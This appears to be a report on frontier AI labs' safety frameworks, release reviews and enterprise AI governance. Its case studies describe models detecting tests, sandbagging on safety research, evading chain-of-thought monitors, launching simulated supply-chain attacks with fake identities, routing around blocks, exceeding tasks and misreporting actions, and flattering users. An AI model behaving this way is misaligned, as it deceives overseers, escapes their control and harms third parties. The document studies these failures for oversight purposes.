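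Once a model has crossed a threshold, or seems likely to, staff list the ways the harm could happen. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well these work, and the level of performance the safeguards must reach. To address misuse, staff can argue that the model will refuse to help malicious users, that monitors will catch such users in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. To address harm the model might cause on its own, they can argue that it can't act independently, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. A Safeguards Report presents this case along with the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence.

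No single safeguard is likely to be enough. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same trick may fail every time, but the calculation helps explain why OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts access to the most advanced functions.

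The group must then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase the framework does not quantify. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found version 2 clearer than the original but criticised it for not stating how sure the company had to be, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The group therefore has a lot of discretion, and two competent reviewers could agree on every test result but disagree about whether to release the model.

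OpenAI publishes a system card after the group has made its recommendation and leadership has decided. For a major release, the company promises to disclose the scope of the tests, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above High, it must also describe the safeguards, though it may leave out sensitive details. A card can change after publication, and in September 2026 OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, so they can check whether the card leaves out an objection.

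### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's structure comes from version 3.0 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached its third version in September 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the framework's rule on who reviews the company's response to a worrying test result.

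| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical in three areas | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage; automated research | "Critical capability levels", with alert thresholds that give early warning |
| Internal deployment | Some safeguards at High, more at Critical | Risk Reports include internal models that add significant risk, and always those doing large-scale autonomous research | Reviews include large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
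| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | The company; the Long-Term Benefit Trust gets briefings and can request outside review | Councils such as the AGI Safety Council |
| When a model crosses | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The company follows its own safeguard plan and explains in public why the benefits justify the risk | A council reviews and approves a response plan |

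The main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is that OpenAI's rules prescribe an action when a model crosses a threshold, while Anthropic's now mostly require an argument about risk. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model could help novices make biological weapons present a strong case that neither use nor theft of the model will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. This approach can cover dangers that a checklist would miss, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has broken its rules.

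OpenAI publishes its reports when it deploys a model, whereas Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. A regular schedule suits internal deployment, because risk can build up inside a company without a launch to prompt a review. But a new model may arrive between reports, and version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy revised how the company updates its assessment when that happens.

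Anthropic and OpenAI also set different thresholds for self-improving AI. Anthropic's threshold is AI progress at twice the average speed of 2018–2024. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is progress at five times the speed of 2024. Unless progress in 2024 was much slower than in the preceding years, Anthropic's threshold would be reached well before that one. However, OpenAI could also classify a model as Critical if it were a superhuman research agent.

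### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic wrote that the safety levels in its early policy required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, in a sentence quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Other developers made similar promises, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development among the features these policies shared.

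Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, without promising unconditionally to do the latter. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on what competitors do, and version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic may still choose to pause.

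Some readers felt that Anthropic had broken its word. The person who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones, but conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if rivals did not. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post answered that a policy which depended on rivals could have said so from the start, and that going from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models", but preferred that it do so openly rather than break its commitments silently.

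Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly, but they let the least careful company set the standard that the others have to exceed. Several companies could also each lower their safeguards a little, each correctly judging that its own change made little difference.

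The effect of a pause by one company depends on how its rivals would respond, which nobody has measured. If they took the company's customers and researchers and carried on as before, the pause would achieve little. If some rivals also wanted to slow down, a firm promise from a leading company could make that easier. OpenAI paused some training on its own for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but that is weak evidence of what a pause of six months or a year would do.

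Anthropic's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but its critics make the better argument about the purpose of a commitment. A company doesn't need to promise caution when being cautious is easy. The promise matters when a rival is about to take the lead, so a rule that the company can set aside at that point doesn't bind it. Conditional promises can still work, as they do in arms treaties, if someone can check whether the other side has kept its part. Under both companies' policies, however, the company that would benefit from an exception decides whether its rivals' behaviour justifies one.

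California also has less to enforce when a company removes a promise from the framework it publishes under SB 53. OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law. The framework's risk tiers describe much the same cyber and biological dangers as the Preparedness Framework, but include no instruction to halt development at the highest level.

### How the procedure fails

Thresholds that use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" let a company argue that a model falls just short. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5,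 whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Other developers could make the same promise, which would leave them much less to gain from arguing that a model falls short.

Changes to the rules shortly before a launch are a warning sign. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. The change may have been sensible, since skilled insiders are extremely hard to stop, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had found the old rule unrealistic or just inconvenient. They could see that the rule had changed because Anthropic publishes past versions of its rules and a record of changes.

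It is easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will probably look incapable if testers let it try only once, but an attacker can keep trying. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had not used basic methods such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI rightly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but reviewers still have to guess how much more it can do. If users soon get much better results than the testers did, the original tests were probably too weak.

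A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that Astra is better behaved, and its other tests fit that interpretation. But the result would have been the same if Astra had behaved well because it recognised the test.

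Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find a way around sandbagging or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability. Both are hard when the model can disguise its reasoning as well as its answers. Reviewers can look for signs that a model is treating a task as a test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic also worries that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence about themselves.

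Developers can run short of time for testing. Anthropic's 2024 review found that one round of tests had finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. In response, the company extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That probably produced better tests but left longer periods without any. OpenAI has moved towards automated tests because it releases models more often, and it checks those tests from time to time with slower, deeper studies.

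Little public evidence shows how often launch dates have cut reviews short. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked this policy to growing pressure to release models quickly, and noted accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards. Developers could make shortened reviews easier to detect by stating in each system card how many days testers had with the final version of the model and which planned tests they had not finished.

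## Whether release reviews have stopped or changed releases

Public records of several release decisions since 2025 are detailed enough to show what a review did. The main questions in each case are what the reviewers found, who made the decision, what changed and what the company gave up as a result, whether it would have done the same without a review, and how the model behaved once people were using it. Most of the record comes from the companies, which want to look careful, though OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o case is mostly an admission of error.

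### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them used it for personal advice. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

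OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. Before the launch, staff ran automated tests of the model's manner in conversation and of skills such as maths and coding. They also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered help to malicious users and bad answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and the company looked at their ratings and how they used it. Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model in what they called a "vibe check".

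The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Their complaints were partly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company launched the new version on the strength of the test results, despite the testers' vague concerns, and does not name the person who made that decision.

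The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating that had been used to train the model. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. If people tend to approve of flattery, such ratings encourage it in training and then improve the flattering model's results in the test.

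Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw of this kind. Users like 90% of the flawed updates and 80% of the sound ones, while expert testers are uneasy about 50% of the flawed updates and 10% of the sound ones. If users like an update and the testers are uneasy, and the two reactions are otherwise independent, the chance that it is flawed is

(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 38%.

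Based on the testers' unease alone, the probability that the update is flawed would be 36%. The users' approval should make the company slightly more worried, because flawed updates of this kind are more popular than sound ones.

The review did not change the release, but monitoring afterwards shortened the harm. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Fully withdrawing the model took about another day. OpenAI could withdraw it because it ran on the company's own computers and the previous version still worked. A company that has published a model's weights can't recall them in this way.

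OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

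### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A year later Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. It refused to release the model to the public and offered it only to approved organisations, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). A restricted release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get a comparable tool.

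An outside evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 supported the concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found further improvement in exercises where a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden code, and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers cyberattack as such, so the restriction seems to have come from the company's judgment. That is to its credit, since a developer that only followed its published thresholds could have released the model. But outsiders had no threshold from which to tell when the restriction would end, and it isn't clear who inside Anthropic had the final say. In June the company released a safer version of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn,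 a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Restricting the model mainly cost Anthropic sales, though perhaps fewer than it seems. A model that is expensive to run may suit only a few large customers anyway, and a company can gain publicity by calling a model too dangerous to sell. OpenAI attracted much attention when it held back an early GPT model in 2019. These points make it harder to know whether Anthropic would have restricted the model for commercial reasons alone, though they don't show that its concern was insincere.

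The restriction also gave defenders limited time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. AISI took this as a sign that the advance extended beyond one family of models. Once a rival catches up, the benefit of a restriction is whatever defenders repaired in the meantime, and there is no good public estimate of how many attacks those repairs prevented.

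Choosing customers carefully also doesn't prevent a model from taking unsanctioned actions on its own. In August, AISI said it had documented 19 such actions by the later model Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The people running those tests were the sort of users Anthropic would approve.

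### The Astra pause

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI always said that it would eventually release Astra, so only the timing and the safeguards were undecided.

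OpenAI had begun some of that summer's slowdowns before this finding, though people often attribute all of them to it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored most of this work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, including some training of Astra, and OpenAI dates that pause from the break-in. In the week of the announcement, but before staff had reached their conclusion about Astra, OpenAI employees told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. An accident therefore seems to have caused the two-week pause, and OpenAI might well have paused even without thresholds in its framework.

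The finding about Astra led OpenAI to add further restrictions. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

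OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has disclosed only some of them. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. Staff also had to respond to alerts. Under the rules, they were expected to stop the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, so a cautious team would sometimes interrupt harmless research.

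OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It had not announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how long the delay was. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision to release belonged to the chief executive. The company argued publicly that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, made it stricter with suspicious accounts, and initially limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Monitors would also check the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools. According to The Next Web (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

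OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also sometimes block customers' legitimate work, including efforts to defend their own systems. A company with no review might have added some of these measures anyway, since a cyberattack through its product would be embarrassing and expensive. But it would have had less reason to halt its own research while it built them, so the review probably made the most difference to the decision to halt research.

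Not all the outside evidence supported the Critical rating. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not break into fully hardened ones. Later evidence suggested that OpenAI's caution was right. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI researchers switched off the safeguards that customers encounter and tested both models on a simulated company network. The network's design had been through a security review, and it contained no deliberately planted way in. Both models beat the test, which was the institute's hardest of its kind to date, as Kovacs (2026) reported in December in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

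### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra found

OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of difficult simulated office tasks, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When a warning blocked it, Astra looked for a way round in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 for Sol.

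AISI reached a more worrying result. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. AISI's researchers gave models a simulated hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so the tested model could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, were off.

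In a typical attack, Astra found that its target relied on an open-source project. It wrote malicious code for the project, created a fake identity and tried to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended while the model was still having trouble opening a fake account, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

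Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. When researchers added a line to the ten scenarios with the most attacks, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that line, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs on these scenarios, while the earlier models never asked. Astra always received the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgment, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs.

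These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Astra may obey explicit limits but treat anything not forbidden as allowed, which would explain why a single sentence had such a large effect. But OpenAI also tested an unstated limit, by leaving tempting targets near a very hard task, and Astra left them alone. Astra may instead have recognised the simulations. Souly and colleagues think this may have encouraged some of the attacks, in which case the 29% figure is too high. Recognising a simulation could also have encouraged good behaviour in OpenAI's tests, which would make those results too favourable. Neither set of tests can establish how Astra would act when it believes the consequences are real.

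The outside testing was also rushed. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. It found very little of the deception it tested for, but the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its safeguards, so it is odd that Apollo got so little time to check the result.

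OpenAI knew about the simulated attacks when it released Astra, and described AISI's early results in the system card. Attacks occurred in 60 of the 499 early runs (12%). The researchers published a higher figure on 28 September, possibly because they had made their simulations more realistic after early testing. They expected that OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of the behaviour.

That makes the safeguards very important, and one of them had become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in this reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers told it to. The company disclosed this and still released Astra, mainly because of its good results in alignment tests. Monitors could still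 catch openly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, but they would have difficulty detecting a model that deliberately did poor work.

Two months later, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. Before the release, AISI had tested for roughly this problem, sabotage of safety research, and found no instances.

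### GPT-6.1 cancelled, GPT-6.2 released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and one on reporting what it had done.

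This is the clearest case of a review stopping a release. Staff had raised the problem internally, but it isn't clear whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the foundation's safety committee made the final decision. OpenAI cancelled the release because of the model's behaviour, which it had promised after the GPT-4o failure to treat as grounds for blocking a launch. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI's tests of deception could rarely have blocked a launch. The rule change may have mattered, although even without it a company might reject a model that misleads its own researchers.

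*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave up a model it expected to be much better at working without human help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Training that makes an agent more persistent can also make it more willing to ignore a limit, so the same training may have produced both the abilities that made GPT-6.1 attractive and the behaviour that led OpenAI to cancel it.

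OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to cancel. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI had recently admitted to several incidents in which its agents entered other organisations' systems, and another one would have been very damaging. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so cancelling its successor left no gap in the product range. OpenAI might have held the model back even without a formal review, once staff had used it for a few weeks. The evaluations probably led it to decide sooner and made the decision easier to defend.

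GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. AISI reported that, with its safeguards off, it beat the same simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra had beaten, so this release also relies on safeguards to prevent misuse. The test measured hacking skill, not whether GPT-6.2 is more honest than GPT-6.1 or better at keeping to its task.

Outsiders can't check how much worse GPT-6.1 was than GPT-6 Astra, because the company promises system cards only for models it releases. A short public report on each cancelled model, with its scores on the tests it failed, would show how poor the results must be for the company to cancel a release.

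### Grok's image editing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added safeguards to its chatbot, Grok, after people had already been harmed. In late December 2025, the company let users of the social network X ask Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. Many users had Grok undress women or put them in sexual poses, and some did the same with pictures of children. The altered images appeared in public, often in reply to the person in the photograph.

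On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse the feature but did not stop the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

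No public record shows what, if anything, a review found before the launch. The problem was easy to anticipate, because "nudify" apps had existed for years and a tester could have tried the obvious request in a minute. A remedy was also available, since xAI announced one within about three weeks of launching the feature. Delaying the launch by that long would have done the company little harm and spared the people in the photographs. xAI changed the product because of public anger and pressure from regulators, and the fix was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok some weeks later, it still produced sexualised images of people after being told that they did not consent.

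### Comparing the decisions

| Release | What reviewers found | Decision and cost | Likely result without the review | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores and user ratings; some testers uneasy | Released, then withdrawn within days | The same | Flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unusual hacking ability | Approved organisations only; lost sales | Unclear, as commercial reasons may have pointed the same way | Safer version released in June; a rival's model soon completed a similar attack test |
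| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyber capability; mixed evidence on behaviour | Delayed and released with more safeguards; slower research, heavy monitoring | Some delay because of the Hugging Face break-in, but probably fewer restrictions | Underperformed on safety research, mostly unnoticed by monitors |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its tasks and misreported its actions | Cancelled; lost a more independent agent | Possibly released in October | Never reached the public |
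| Grok image editing, December 2025 | No public record | Released; restricted after an outcry | The same | Sexualised images of women and children; fix incomplete |

Reviews can delay, narrow or cancel a release. The Astra decisions are good evidence of this because OpenAI gave up something valuable each time. They are also a marked change from April 2025, when the company overrode its testers to release a routine update.

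However, much of the caution came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI rewrote its launch rules because of GPT-4o and tightened its research controls because of the Hugging Face break-in, while xAI acted only after governments had. A review is supposed to catch some failures before they happen, which matters most for accidents that a company could not reverse in four days.

Dramatic decisions are also more likely to become public. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and the public still does not know which releases the foundation's committee asked to delay. Other companies may have dropped dangerous models or ignored their own testers without disclosing it, so a few well-known cases can't show which happens more often.

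None of this shows that reviews have reduced harm. No customer used GPT-6.1, so it harmed none, but it might have harmed few if OpenAI had released it with the same monitors as GPT-6 Astra. Restricting Mythos Preview may have prevented serious attacks, or attackers may have used other models instead. Determining whether reviews reduce harm would require knowing how often released models cause harm for a given amount of use, and how that rate changes when a company reviews them more strictly. Developers have much of the data on how often models cause harm, in their monitoring logs and customer complaints, but have published little of it.

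## How adopters list, rank and approve their uses of AI

A developer reviews a handful of major models a year, while an adopter makes many smaller decisions and often learns of a product only after staff have started using it. To keep control, the adopter has to list its uses of AI, give each an owner and a risk tier, question the vendor, set conditions, approve or refuse the use, and review it again when something changes.

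Two documents shape much of this work. One is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the results an organisation should achieve and lets it choose the methods and, mostly, the order in which to pursue them. NIST is now revising the framework. The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year. It covers the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern AI, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. NIST has matched its framework point by point to the final draft of the standard.

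| Step | What NIST's framework asks for | Matching topics in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A way to list AI systems, with resources that reflect the organisation's risk priorities | Records of data, tools, computing and staff |
| Owners | Documented roles; executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk | Roles and authorities; leadership; management review |
| Risk tier | An amount of risk management that fits the organisation's risk tolerance; the likelihood and size of each impact | Risk assessment; impact assessment |
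| Vendor | Policies on third-party risks; a fallback if a high-risk bought system fails | Suppliers; division of responsibilities |
| Conditions | Defined human oversight; controls on bought components | Technical documentation; information for users |
| Approval | A decision on whether the system does its job and whether to go ahead | Intended use; testing |
| Later review | Monitoring in use; periodic review; safe retirement | Monitoring; repeated risk and impact assessments |

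NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two employers could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

### Two tools at one employer

Suppose an employer wants one tool to summarise meetings and another to rank job applicants. Each needs an entry in the employer's AI inventory that records its purpose, the vendor, the data that goes in, the people it affects and who acts on the output. Listing uses is better than listing products, because the same chatbot can draft a newsletter or assess a request for sick leave.

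An employer can build the list by asking departments what they use, but the answers go out of date quickly. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for AI governance in large organisations, recommends updating the inventory whenever a system joins the company's platforms or goes through a release. The purchasing department could refuse to pay for a tool, and IT could refuse to issue logins, until the tool is in the inventory. This would catch the ranking tool, because the company pays for it, but could miss the summariser if the vendor of the company's video-call software switched it on in an update. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, lists AI features in existing business software as one way unapproved AI gets in, so someone also has to check update notices for them.

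*AGL-1* asks for a business owner and a technical owner for each system. The head of recruitment is the obvious business owner for the ranking tool. Several departments use the summariser, so the company might choose the manager in charge of office software as its business owner and make each meeting's organiser responsible for the accuracy of the summary.

A use's tier depends mainly on how badly a mistake could hurt someone and whether anybody would notice in time. People who attended a meeting can correct a bad summary of it, but a rejected applicant never sees the ranking and can't tell that it was wrong. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), a study of 480 AI incidents, argues against reviewing every system equally closely and puts discrimination in its top tier, alongside safety failures. The EU's AI Act also treats software that sorts applicants as high-risk.

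The vendor of the summariser should explain where it stores recordings, who can access them and whether it trains models on them. The vendor of the ranking tool should explain more, especially how it defined a good applicant. If it trained the tool to predict whom past recruiters hired, the tool can reproduce their prejudices and still score well in the vendor's tests. A vendor may refuse to give details, citing trade secrets. The employer could accept some missing details about the summariser, but it should reject the ranking tool if the vendor doesn't provide results for different groups of applicants.

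| | Meeting summaries | Ranking of job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Low | High |
| Evidence | Terms on storage and training; a security check; a week's trial in which attendees mark errors | Intended jobs and countries; training data; results by sex, age and ethnic group; a bias audit; a test on the employer's own past applications |
| Conditions | Everyone present knows it is on; off in disciplinary, medical and legal meetings; the organiser corrects the summary before sending it | Recruiters make every rejection; they also read a random sample of low-ranked applications; applicants can ask a person to reconsider; the vendor gives notice of updates |
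| Approver | The business owner, on a standard form | The AI committee, with the head of human resources accepting the remaining risk in writing |
| Next review | After a year, or when the use changes | After three months, then every six months and before each update |

Even if recruiters must make every rejection, the tool can still reject applicants in effect. If 400 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 40 it ranks highest, the tool has in effect rejected the other 360. The random sample helps the employer check whether strong applicants are being ranked too low. If 4% of the low-ranked applicants were strong, a recruiter who read 50 of their applications, chosen at random, would have an 87% chance of finding at least one strong applicant.

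The committee should also ask whether the employer needs the ranking tool at all. NIST's *Manage*, guidance that accompanies the framework, points out that AI may not be the right solution to a business problem. If most unsuitable applicants lack a driving licence that the job requires, a single question on the application form would remove them more cheaply and fairly. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which draws on experience of auditing AI systems, attributes discrimination in real incidents less to the difficulty of removing bias than to the lack of a process requiring a fairness check before deployment.

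A use can change tier while the software stays the same. Suppose a manager starts using the meeting summaries in annual appraisals to judge how much each employee contributes. The summariser now affects people's pay, and employees can't easily contest it. With only a yearly review, the organisation might not notice for eleven months, so the owner needs to watch for new purposes, new groups of people, new kinds of data and vendor updates.

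*Post-Deployment Accountability* recommends internal monitoring for organisations that can afford only one measure. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Organisations had internally monitored only 24 of the 480 incidents, and those careful enough to monitor their systems probably handled incidents better for other reasons too.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A vendor might answer the employer's questions by sending its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate attests that the vendor has processes for governing AI, but not that the ranking tool is accurate or fair, or that anyone has tested it on applicants like the employer's. The employer should ask which parts of the company the certificate covers and still ask for the product's test results.

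*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO 9001, which certifies an organisation's quality management without specifying what any product must do. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for each AI system. The EU has not adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard, so a certificate is not enough to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

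Jarvers studied a certified startup while serving as its AI governance officer. The startup had about ten people in development and related roles, and in November 2025 eight of them spent 90 minutes in a workshop going through 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. Until then, governance had consisted mainly of what Jarvers knew and documents that others rarely used. One task from the workshop was to tell the team about the company's own ISO/IEC 42001 risk management.

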